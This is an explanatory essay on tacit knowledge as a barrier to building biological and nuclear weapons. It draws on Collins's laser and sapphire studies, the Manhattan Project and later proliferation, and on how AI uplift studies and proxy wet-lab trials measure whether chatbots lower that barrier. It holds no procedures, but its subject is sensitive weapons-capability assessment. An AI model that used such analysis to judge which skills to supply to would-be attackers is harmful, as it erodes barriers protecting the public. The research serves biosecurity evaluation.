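# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to catastrophic misuse, and how to measure whether AI lowers it

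## Why instructions may not be enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not written down, or cannot. Scholars who study nuclear and biological weapons have long offered it as one reason why so few groups have managed to build such weapons, although much of the underlying science is public. They reason that something other than information must be in short supply, and that know-how is one candidate.

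Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay that draws on interviews with laboratory scientists, that written instructions may not be enough in biology. Step-by-step laboratory protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been in print for decades, but she says the difficulty begins when someone tries to carry them out. If she is right, a tool that only makes information easier to find should change little, while one that also supplied the skill could change a great deal. The debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction is in large part about which kind of tool AI is.

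### Five requirements and one bottleneck

It helps to separate five things that an attacker needs:

- Intent: someone has to want to cause mass harm, and to want it by this means rather than with a gun.
- Information: facts and instructions that someone has set down and others can copy.
- Materials: ingredients, equipment, a place to work, and the money for all of it.
- Skill: the ability to do the work, and to notice when it is going wrong.
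- Organisation: people who can work together for long enough, so that each stage of the project fits the next.

Lists of what a weapon requires often leave out skill. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* goes through one for a nuclear device (specialists, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, a site) and notes that it omits what people learn by building a bomb. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the historical record of biological weapons programmes points to skill, organisation and joining up the stages as the main obstacles, rather than access to technology.

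A requirement is the bottleneck if relaxing it would produce many more successes than relaxing any of the others. As an invented example, suppose that of 1,000 people with the intent, 80% can get the information, 50% the materials, 25% the organisation and 2% the skill, and that these four are statistically independent. Multiplying the shares gives 0.2%, or two successes. The table shows, for each of the four, how many people would succeed if everyone had it and nothing else changed.

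| Requirement | Share who have it | Successes per 1,000 if everyone had it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 80% | 2.5 |
| Materials | 50% | 4 |
| Organisation | 25% | 8 |
| Skill | 2% | 100 |

Perfect information adds half a success, because most of these people could already get it. Skill has far more room to improve. Even a modest tool that raised the skilled share from 2% to 10% would raise the total from two successes to ten. The bottleneck claim is therefore a reason for concern as well as reassurance, because if skill is what holds attackers back, anything that erodes that barrier matters more than anything else on the list.

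The assumption of independence is surely false. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. A doctorate is a loose measure of the relevant skill because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses, each stage of a weapons programme calls for different expertise. Still, hardly any of the many skilled people want to hurt anyone, and the people who do seldom have the training. This is why Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries in an essay quoted by Transformer about AI giving ability to people who have the motive but little else.

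Taken alone, the rarity of attacks is therefore weak evidence for the bottleneck claim, since it could be explained about as well by almost nobody trying as by a lack of skill. The practitioners Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gave nine reasons why biological weapons are rare. One was difficulty, and another was that they make bad weapons. Better evidence has to come from people who did try, or from experiments that hold the other requirements fixed.

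### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Most of this literature uses definitions from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). As quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), they define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into "words or symbols" and so store, copy and pass on impersonally, for example in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People gain it through their own practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

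The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had earlier summed up this idea in his book *The Tacit Dimension*, writing that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle, but that this did not mean he could tell anyone how he kept his balance. A rider may have no theory of balance, or a wrong one, and still be able to ride.

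Polanyi anticipated the objection that people teach each other to ride bicycles. He answered that the teacher's words work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out. A pupil who bridges the gap between the instruction and the act has discovered something the teacher could not put into words. Polanyi thought this gap could be narrowed, since studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which can help in training. But a person who has learned these acts separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

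The New York Times (2026) gives a harmless laboratory example in a report on Transfyr, a start-up that films scientists at work and uses AI to log what they do. One technician, Charlie Low, had a reputation for "magic hands" because her experiments tended to work. The cameras recorded her extracting RNA, a routine procedure, and mistakenly starting her timer after the reaction had begun, so a step meant to last 90 seconds lasted 120. The extra time improved the result. Low did not know she was doing this, and a colleague who followed the written protocol exactly would have got a worse result without knowing why.

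The bicycle and the timer both involve tacit knowledge, but they differ in a way that matters for AI. One line of text could record Low's slip once somebody had noticed it, but no written instruction will keep a beginner upright on a bicycle. The phrase "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" covers both cases, so scholars distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge: weak, which could be put into words; somatic, which is held in the body; and communal, which is spread across a team.

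People disagree about how much ordinary laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera describes even pipetting, or moving small volumes of liquid, as a craft that takes a long time to learn. A reader with laboratory experience commented on her essay that this was a slight exaggeration, because most solutions require only basic coordination and familiarity with the instrument, and first-year courses teach students to spot the common measuring errors. One anonymous comment doesn't settle the question, but people who work at the bench evidently disagree about how high the barrier is, and any estimate based on expert testimony is subject to the same disagreement.

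### What a model can do that a manual cannot

Before large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), the argument was mostly about documents. A skilled colleague can answer follow-up questions, or look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, and a good part of tacit knowledge passes between people this way. Current LLMs can at least attempt both, which a document cannot do.

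Chatbots may give bad actors more help than search engines do, although early sceptics held that they added nothing. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that there was a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and hunting for the pieces, probably without success. A model can also mention a factor that the user did not know to ask about and so would not have searched for.

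People use models in this way when they have them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had beginners work in a laboratory, some with access to LLMs. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the model to analyse. Yet the groups with and without LLMs both found YouTube the most helpful resource. One plausible reading is that beginners are held back partly because they haven't seen another person's hands doing the job, and that in mid-2025 videos still showed them this better than chatbots did.

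Specialists draw opposite conclusions about what this means for tacit knowledge. Harvard's Belfer Center holds that LLMs and open-source biological tools can help users troubleshoot and can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they propose breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and suggest that a model might be able to put guidance for each into words.

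Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a model's troubleshooting advice only adds to a user's explicit knowledge. It doesn't give them hands-on skill, and a user without a grounding in the field cannot tell good advice from bad. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but notes that others think these barriers are overstated.

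The two camps are partly talking about different things. A patient, well-read adviser could supply much of what beginners lack if most of it resembles Low's timer, but if most of it resembles the bicycle, the adviser can only shorten the practice, not replace it. Nobody can work out the proportions by reasoning alone.

### What researchers mean by uplift

Uplift, the quantity in dispute, is how much having an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with a stated alternative. The size of the uplift depends heavily on that alternative, which is easy to overlook. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the internet without AI as the alternative. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares people using the company's new model, Beam, with people using Kimi K3, a rival model.

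Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10% of people succeed at some task with only the internet, 20% with an older model and 21% with a new one. The new model more than doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only one percentage point compared with the older model. A developer deciding whether one more release adds to the risk may care about the comparison with the older model, whereas a government that wants to know how far AI as a whole has lowered the barrier needs the comparison with the internet. The internet-only baseline is also becoming artificial. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to steer their comparison group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results.

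Uplift also depends on whom the researchers test. A novice is a person with little or no hands-on experience of the task, but researchers set the threshold differently in each study. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, though few had done much laboratory work. A result for one of these groups may not hold for another, let alone for a trained scientist moving into a neighbouring speciality.

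The cheapest way to test an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A benchmark can show what a model knows, but it leaves out the person using the model, who may ask the wrong question, misread the answer or lack the manual skill to act on it. Hong and colleagues note that existing biology benchmarks do not capture hands-on skill. Tests with human participants can capture some of these factors. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the researchers there distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which is being better able to describe or plan a procedure, from real uplift, which is being better able to carry it out. The commentary argues that only real uplift reflects the scarce skill. Measuring it requires a wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and reagents. Reflection's trial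 stopped at written plans, and the company acknowledges that it therefore does not capture tacit knowledge or laboratory skill.

Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so wet-lab studies use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. Hong and colleagues gave participants five such tasks, with goals but no instructions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers supplied the materials and removed the need for organisation and intent, which left information and skill from the five requirements. This is a sensible design for studying tacit knowledge, but it means that the success rate is not an estimate of anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

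To get from one to the other, a reader needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is and what skills, money and aims they have. A lone beginner, a trained microbiologist with two friends, and a government institute face different bottlenecks, and the same AI system might help one of them and be useless to the others. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse dangerous requests, describes uplift studies as directly testing the threat models behind AI safeguards. "Directly" is too strong, because a study tests a threat model only to the extent that its volunteers resemble the attacker and its proxy tasks resemble the attacker's work.

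The last method is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI system. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more capable ones might all choose AI, and their success would be weak evidence that the tool helped. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the tool. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to have LLMs and 76 to work without them, and followed them for eight weeks. The people judging the results did not know who was in which group. The participants did know, because a chatbot has no placebo, and their expectations could have affected how hard they tried.

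### Why most of the evidence comes from biology

The academic argument about tacit knowledge and weapons developed largely around the nuclear bomb, but nearly all the experiments on AI are about biology. One reason is that nuclear materials are easier to control. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a kind of uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce and that governments can count and guard. Biology has no bottleneck as tight. Living things multiply, many dangerous ones occur in nature, and hospitals, universities and drug companies use the equipment and methods every day.

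Because the materials barrier is lower, skill and organisation matter more, and so does whether AI can supply the skill. This does not mean that biological weapons are easy to make, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has spent much of her career arguing against that inference. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she discusses difficulties that biological programmes face and nuclear ones do not.

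The other reason is that, because the methods are ordinary, a researcher can rent a laboratory, recruit students and watch them attempt harmless procedures that use much the same skills. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment with a bomb core, so the nuclear evidence comes mainly from history and interviews. The experimental findings about AI come only from biology, which Olvera says people learn by apprenticeship, more as in plumbing or surgery than in other technical fields. Success rates in cell culture may therefore be a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help a would-be chemist or bomb designer.

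## The kinds of tacit knowledge and how each is passed on

Much of what scholars believe about tacit knowledge in laboratories goes back to Harry Collins, a British sociologist who began following physicists in the early 1970s as they tried to copy one another's equipment. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard the term until a referee told him his first paper was about it. Nearly 40 years later he divided the concept into three kinds, and biosecurity specialists use a similar division. His laboratory studies show why he thought one concept was not enough.

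### Copying a laser

The first study concerned the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years before announcing it in early 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Success was easy to recognise because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

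Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. The first attempt after a visit often failed and led to more visits and calls. It also mattered whom they learned from. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

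One obstacle was the length of a wire. A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (a property that slows sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode on a metal frame, so they built a frame too. The electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than one laboratory thought. It had received equations for their shape, along with the impression that they had to be very precise, and found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. A sentence saying that the shape did not have to be exact would have helped the first laboratory.

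Collins inferred that learning to build the laser was more like learning a language or a skill than like collecting items of information. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because many of the texts were poor. He thought the early articles were little more than claims to priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. In 1974 he wrote that the publications seemed to have "no significant information content", but in 2021 he remembered "very good information in the journals". If his 1974 judgement is right, we cannot tell from this case whether a good manual would have been enough.

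When Collins wrote, a fairer test had just begun. A journal had printed unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American university laboratory was trying to follow them. It began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out. He also conceded that the laboratories he studied were not a random sample, that a new experimental field suited his thesis unusually well, and that somebody might reinvent the device without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory had in fact come within six months of the Canadians on a second, more complicated design.

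### Ringing a crystal

Secrecy matters less in the second study, because by the end the people with the skill were working hard to pass it on. For about 20 years physicists at Moscow State University had claimed that sapphire has an exceptionally high quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. The claim interested people who were designing mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, and its vibration takes *t* seconds to fade to about 37% of its starting size, then

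Q = π × *f* × *t*.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that the Moscow group's best Q was 4 × 10⁸, while the best anyone else had achieved before 1999 was about 5 × 10⁷. At the crystals' frequency of around 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with the Moscow group's Q rings for 53 minutes, and one with the lower Q rings for less than seven.

An experimenter measures Q by hanging a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, setting it vibrating and timing how quickly the vibration decays. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q, so the hard part is hanging the crystal well.

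In the summer of 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team then worked alone for three weeks with a piece of Russian sapphire and tried twenty ways of hanging it, but the highest Q they measured was 2 × 10⁷. Chekhov later checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q above 10⁸. By September a member of the Glasgow team had reportedly repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

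Some of what the Glasgow team learned was already in print. The Moscow group's book says that a fatty film between thread and crystal is important and suggests pork fat, but it does not say how much to use, and there is no vocabulary for describing such amounts. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow team found by trial and error that only some people's skin would do, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease". Chekhov also used very short threads, because they wasted fewer runs. The book has a diagram of a crystal on such a thread, but a reader could easily take it as schematic. He also taught the team patience. They had tended to accept a reading that came out the same several times in a morning, whereas he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

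Collins is right to claim only that missing tacit knowledge caused some of the 20-year delay. The Glasgow team lost weeks to the poor crystal, for reasons that had nothing to do with skill, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian results independently. Chekhov could also have put much of what he passed on in a letter. Collins recommends that scientists publish how many months and runs a result took, so that others know how long to persevere.

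### Three kinds under two sets of names

In the sapphire paper Collins sorted what passes between laboratories into five categories, which ran from tricks that people conceal to abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that nobody knows how they exercise. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* has three kinds instead:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins says that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind.
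- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and only the community decides what is.

He ranks them as weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to make explicit. Relational and somatic knowledge can both become explicit in principle, while collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He counts building a machine that does the job as making somatic knowledge explicit, so a robot could make a manual skill explicit without any person having acquired it.

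The biosecurity names for these kinds of tacit knowledge appear in Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which credits the categories to Revill and Jefferson's *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014). Writing before today's chatbots, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge, but that analysts who ignored what remained got a distorted picture of the threat.

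Weak tacit knowledge is roughly what Collins calls relational, and somatic means the same in both schemes. Communal knowledge differs from Collins's collective knowledge in that it is spread across a particular team, often of people from different disciplines. Collective knowledge belongs to a whole society or profession, and most adults already have a great deal of it. Collins thinks that none of the deepest kind had to pass between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both already shared the language of science. A team's communal knowledge is scarce by nature. Part of it may also be weak in Collins's sense, as when two colleagues each know half of something and have never discussed it.

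### How people acquire each kind

Weak tacit knowledge stays unwritten because journals are short of space, rivals guard their tricks, and experts forget what beginners do not know. Sometimes the experts have not noticed it themselves, as with the technician whose late timer improved her RNA. Learners can ask about it if they know what to ask. Otherwise it is better to watch, since a visitor can pick up an expert's habit without either of them noticing. Passing on such a detail may take a minute, but finding out that it is missing can take far longer. Collins estimates that talking to another British laboratory about the electrodes would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. To make such knowledge explicit, somebody has to notice it and write it down, which becomes easier as researchers understand their methods better.

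Somatic knowledge stays unwritten because words are too coarse or too slow to guide a movement. Collins mentions cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly and its rider would have more time to follow a rule. People learn these skills by practising with feedback, and watching others shows them what to aim for. Learning time varies enormously between skills, and SecureBio has ranked laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Somatic knowledge also includes trained judgement. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the look of the grease on a crystal whether there was enough. Reference photographs might have taught a newcomer some of that judgement.

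Communal knowledge is hard to write down because no single person has all of it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a team creates it by working together and tends to lose it when the team separates, even though each member keeps their own skills. She adds that an organisation's habits and the way it divides up work also hold know-how. A newcomer acquires communal knowledge by joining the group and staying. Collins's two studies offer little evidence of how long this takes, since in both, one small group learned a single technique from another. Good records and regular meetings can make part of a group's communal knowledge explicit.

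Real tasks usually require all the kinds of tacit knowledge at once, and the kinds feel alike to the learner. Collins thinks this is why people took so long to tell them apart.

### A worked example: keeping a sourdough starter alive

A sourdough starter is a living culture of yeast and bacteria in flour and water. Like a laboratory culture, it needs feeding, a suitable temperature and someone who notices when it is unhealthy. The table lists what the staff of a small bakery might know about their starter, with a rough judgement of how each part could be passed on to a newcomer.

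| What the newcomer needs to know | Kind | Text | Photograph | Video | Live correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much flour and water to add, and when | Explicit | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed |
| That the jar does best on the warm shelf by the oven | Weak | Yes, if anyone thinks of it | By luck | By luck | Yes |
| What a starter looks like when it is ready | Weak, but easier to show than to say | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
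| How stiff the mixture should feel | Somatic | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, in person |
| Which sour smell means trouble | Somatic | Partly | No | No | Yes, in person |
| How the night shift's feeding fits the morning's baking | Communal | Partly | No | Partly | Only by working the shifts |

The warm shelf, like the capacitor lead, is a detail that the instructions leave out. The baker who wrote them has always kept the jar there and sees no reason to mention it. A photograph of the jar might show the oven, but the newcomer would have to realise that the oven mattered. An adviser who knew about starters in general could solve the problem by asking where the newcomer keeps the jar.

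An adviser watching through a camera can correct a beginner's movements or comment on the bubbles, but cannot smell the mixture or feel how stiff it is. The adviser has to rely on the beginner's descriptions, which are unreliable because the beginner lacks the experience to judge smell and stiffness.

Another item, judging whether a loaf is good enough to sell, is collective in Collins's sense. In his analysis of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work but not this judgement. A newcomer to baking who has eaten the town's bread all their life may already be better at it than a visiting expert.

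### Sandbrink's prediction

Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, used the biosecurity categories to predict what AI would change. He expected that AI laboratory assistants could lower the weak barrier, by supplying undocumented tweaks to protocols, and the communal one, by drawing on many disciplines at once. The somatic barrier, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, "may remain largely untouched". Later, more advanced laboratory robots that take instructions from language models might reduce the need for human hands and so remove the somatic barrier too. He also suggested that people who believed an assistant had made the work possible might be more willing to try, which would add to the risk even if the assistant helped each of them only a little.

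He offered all this as speculation that needed evidence. The part about weak knowledge is the most likely to be right, because weak knowledge can by definition be put into words. Even so, an assistant can supply a detail only if somebody wrote it down or if it follows from general principles. A model could work out the problem with the capacitor lead from physics, but it would be less likely to arrive at Fred's grease.

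The communal part of the argument is weaker. Sandbrink describes communal knowledge as emerging where many areas of expertise meet, and a system trained on the literature of all those areas might well stand in for an absent specialist. But if a team creates its communal knowledge by working together, much of it will concern the team's own equipment and division of labour, which no training text covers. In the bakery, an assistant could explain fermentation to the night shift, but it could not tell them that the morning shift always takes more starter on Fridays unless somebody had given it that information.

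The somatic part may be slightly too pessimistic, even without robots. An assistant that can watch a beginner work cannot practise for them, but it might help them waste less practice. Experiments are needed to find out how much difference that makes.

### Could the claim be wrong?

An obvious objection is that tacit knowledge can be used to account for any outcome. If a laboratory fails, it lacked tacit knowledge, and if it succeeds, it must have acquired some. Used this way, the concept explains nothing. Collins found that neither side of a visit could necessarily tell at the time whether anything useful had passed between them, so the diagnosis usually comes after the result. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that retells the sapphire story, calls the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

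The breadth of the relational category is a further problem. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions the category's name and definition, and *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) uses the category to illustrate how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Collins counts secrets as tacit while they are kept. That may be reasonable in sociology, but it is awkward in security policy, because a single leaked document could destroy a barrier that depends on secrets but not one that depends on manual skill.

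Policy writers have stretched the term to suit their purposes. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found that several influential reports on synthetic biology never used it, and that the few writers who discussed the idea redefined it. One background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention said that web-based technologies were helping to transfer tacit knowledge. Marris and colleagues object to this because they reserve the term for know-how that people cannot readily codify. But if a strict definition excludes any know-how that turns out to be something people can pass on in text, then the claim that text-based technology cannot erode tacit knowledge is true by definition and useless as a forecast.

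Researchers can avoid this problem by stating their claim before the result is known. A testable claim specifies the task, the missing know-how and its kind, and what would supply it. It also needs a measure of success that both sides accept. Lasers meet this last requirement, but gravitational-wave detectors in the 1970s did not, because physicists were still arguing about whether a working detector should detect anything. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that tacit knowledge itself makes it harder to decide what counts as a successful replication, which is a good reason to choose tasks with an unmistakable result.

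An experiment could then randomly assign beginners to different kinds of help, with the same materials and the same amount of time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% succeed with a standard protocol, 50% with a protocol that observers have expanded after filming experts at work, and 70% with an expert beside them. Better text closes 30 points of the 50-point gap between the first and last groups, so those points reflect weak tacit knowledge. The other 20 points require the expert, or at least nobody has yet written down what the expert supplies. If the first group did as well as the last, tacit knowledge would not be a barrier to that task.

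An expert also provides company and confidence, which helped keep the Glasgow team going through months of failure. To account for this, a fourth group should work beside an encouraging companion who has read everything about the task but never done it, like the middlemen from whom nobody learned to build a laser. If that group also reached 70%, the expert's practical experience did not cause the improvement. Measuring communal knowledge requires a separate comparison between teams that have worked together before and teams of equally skilled strangers. Multiple-choice questions cannot replace these comparisons because they test only the know-how that somebody has put into words.

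Adding a group that receives the standard protocol and an AI assistant would test Sandbrink's hypothesis. If the last 20 points are manual skill, that group should finish near 50%. A result close to 20% would mean that the assistant was not supplying even the weak kind of tacit knowledge, and a result close to 70% would mean that it was making up for something he expected it not to help with.

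## What past weapons programmes show

The evidence about weapons themselves comes from past programmes, because researchers cannot randomly assign governments to build weapons with or without expert help. In several of these programmes, people worked from somebody else's plans or alongside somebody who had done the work before, so the programmes are a rough test of whether instructions are enough.

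The best-known argument from the nuclear record comes from the 1995 article in which MacKenzie and Spinardi defined explicit and tacit knowledge. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints it with few changes. The two sociologists draw on the building of the first atomic bombs, interviews with later designers, and the experience of countries that developed nuclear weapons afterwards.

### Building the first bomb

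By the spring of 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Robert Serber set it out in five lectures for the first recruits to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that would design the weapon. Some of his colleagues expected the design to be easy once factories had made enough fissile material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had written in 1942 that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000.

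Some of that growth had little to do with tacit knowledge. For example, the laboratory took on purifying plutonium. In 1944 new measurements of plutonium also forced it to abandon one of its designs, but the knowledge it had lacked was a fact that anyone could write down afterwards. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on the practical problems, which were too varied for any small group to solve. Los Alamos even hired an entomologist, because it needed people who were good at handling tiny samples.

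Their clearest example of tacit knowledge is that of Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist with immense experience in a branch of physics that the Los Alamos scientists knew less well. When the work moved into this branch, the scientists' approach was too mathematical to give them much feel for what was happening. Taylor supplied most of the simple, intuitive considerations they lacked. He did this in conversation, so at least some of what he knew was weak tacit knowledge.

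MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the rest of the story could also be explained if the physicists simply lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the history suggests otherwise, but the conclusion is tentative because the historians who wrote the accounts had not been asking this question.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed more than 40 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, between 1989 and 1991. By then designers had programs of up to a million lines, decades of test results and some of the world's fastest computers, which made the laboratories a strong test of whether explicit knowledge could replace experience.

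Nuclear weapons designers said that computers had not replaced their judgement. Their programs left out important physics, so they had to judge which parts of a calculation to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the force of the explosion came within 25% of it. They said a new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and might take ten to train fully. One man tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than 80.

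Much of this judgement was communal. Younger designers learned by working with older ones, and no design went into production until colleagues had examined it critically. Older interviewees also remembered a three-year halt to testing that began in 1958. As it went on, people came to believe their calculations, especially younger staff after some senior colleagues had left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. This is good evidence that calculation without testing leads to overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the departed designers would have spotted the mistake.

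These witnesses had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge. Some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that skills fade without tests supports the case against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge, although the specialists had some reason to defend their programs.

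The two authors themselves raise a limitation that is harder to overcome. Nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, close to the limit of what would function at all. Simpler, bulkier weapons leave more room for error, so the designers' experience may be a poor guide to how much judgement those weapons require.

### Copying somebody else's bomb

The history of proliferation is more relevant evidence, because a state's first bomb is usually fairly basic. If tacit knowledge matters, a country with a good description of a bomb should still take a long time to build one, and its copy may well differ from the original.

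In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, gave the Soviet Union an excellent description of the American plutonium bomb, including a detailed diagram. The Soviet team decided that copying the bomb was the safest course. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The information did save effort by giving the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

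Besides documents, Britain had more than 20 members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom compiled a manual from memory. These veterans knew what the finished parts of the weapon should be like, but often not how to make them. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, which would also work on reactors, had assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

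The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five nuclear states.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with designers |
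| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Very little, though the Soviet Union trained many of its nuclear engineers |

None of the later states built a bomb faster than the Americans, who had started with no example to follow. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that each had to redo much of the work. But one comparison in the table fits their argument poorly. If tacit knowledge passes between people, Britain should have gained a great deal from its Los Alamos veterans, yet it took as long as France, which had no such veterans in weapon design. They point out that the veterans had not covered every part of the work and that other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Britain also had less money for producing fissile material, and had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed in America. These explanations are reasonable, though the missing numerical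 results were explicit knowledge rather than tacit.

The British bomb differed from the American one, as the theory predicts. But the British made the first change for safety, and a team with perfect skill might have done the same. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, while the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight.

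Fissile material complicates all these figures. Each of the five countries had to produce its own, usually at far greater cost than the design, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore, founded in 1952, is an exception because it could use the national stock of material. It also had full access to Los Alamos's written records. Its first two tests failed, and its first hydrogen bomb gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. But Livermore had chosen to try something new, so its failures show what can happen when inexperienced designers depart from a proven design, not that those designers would have been unable to copy one.

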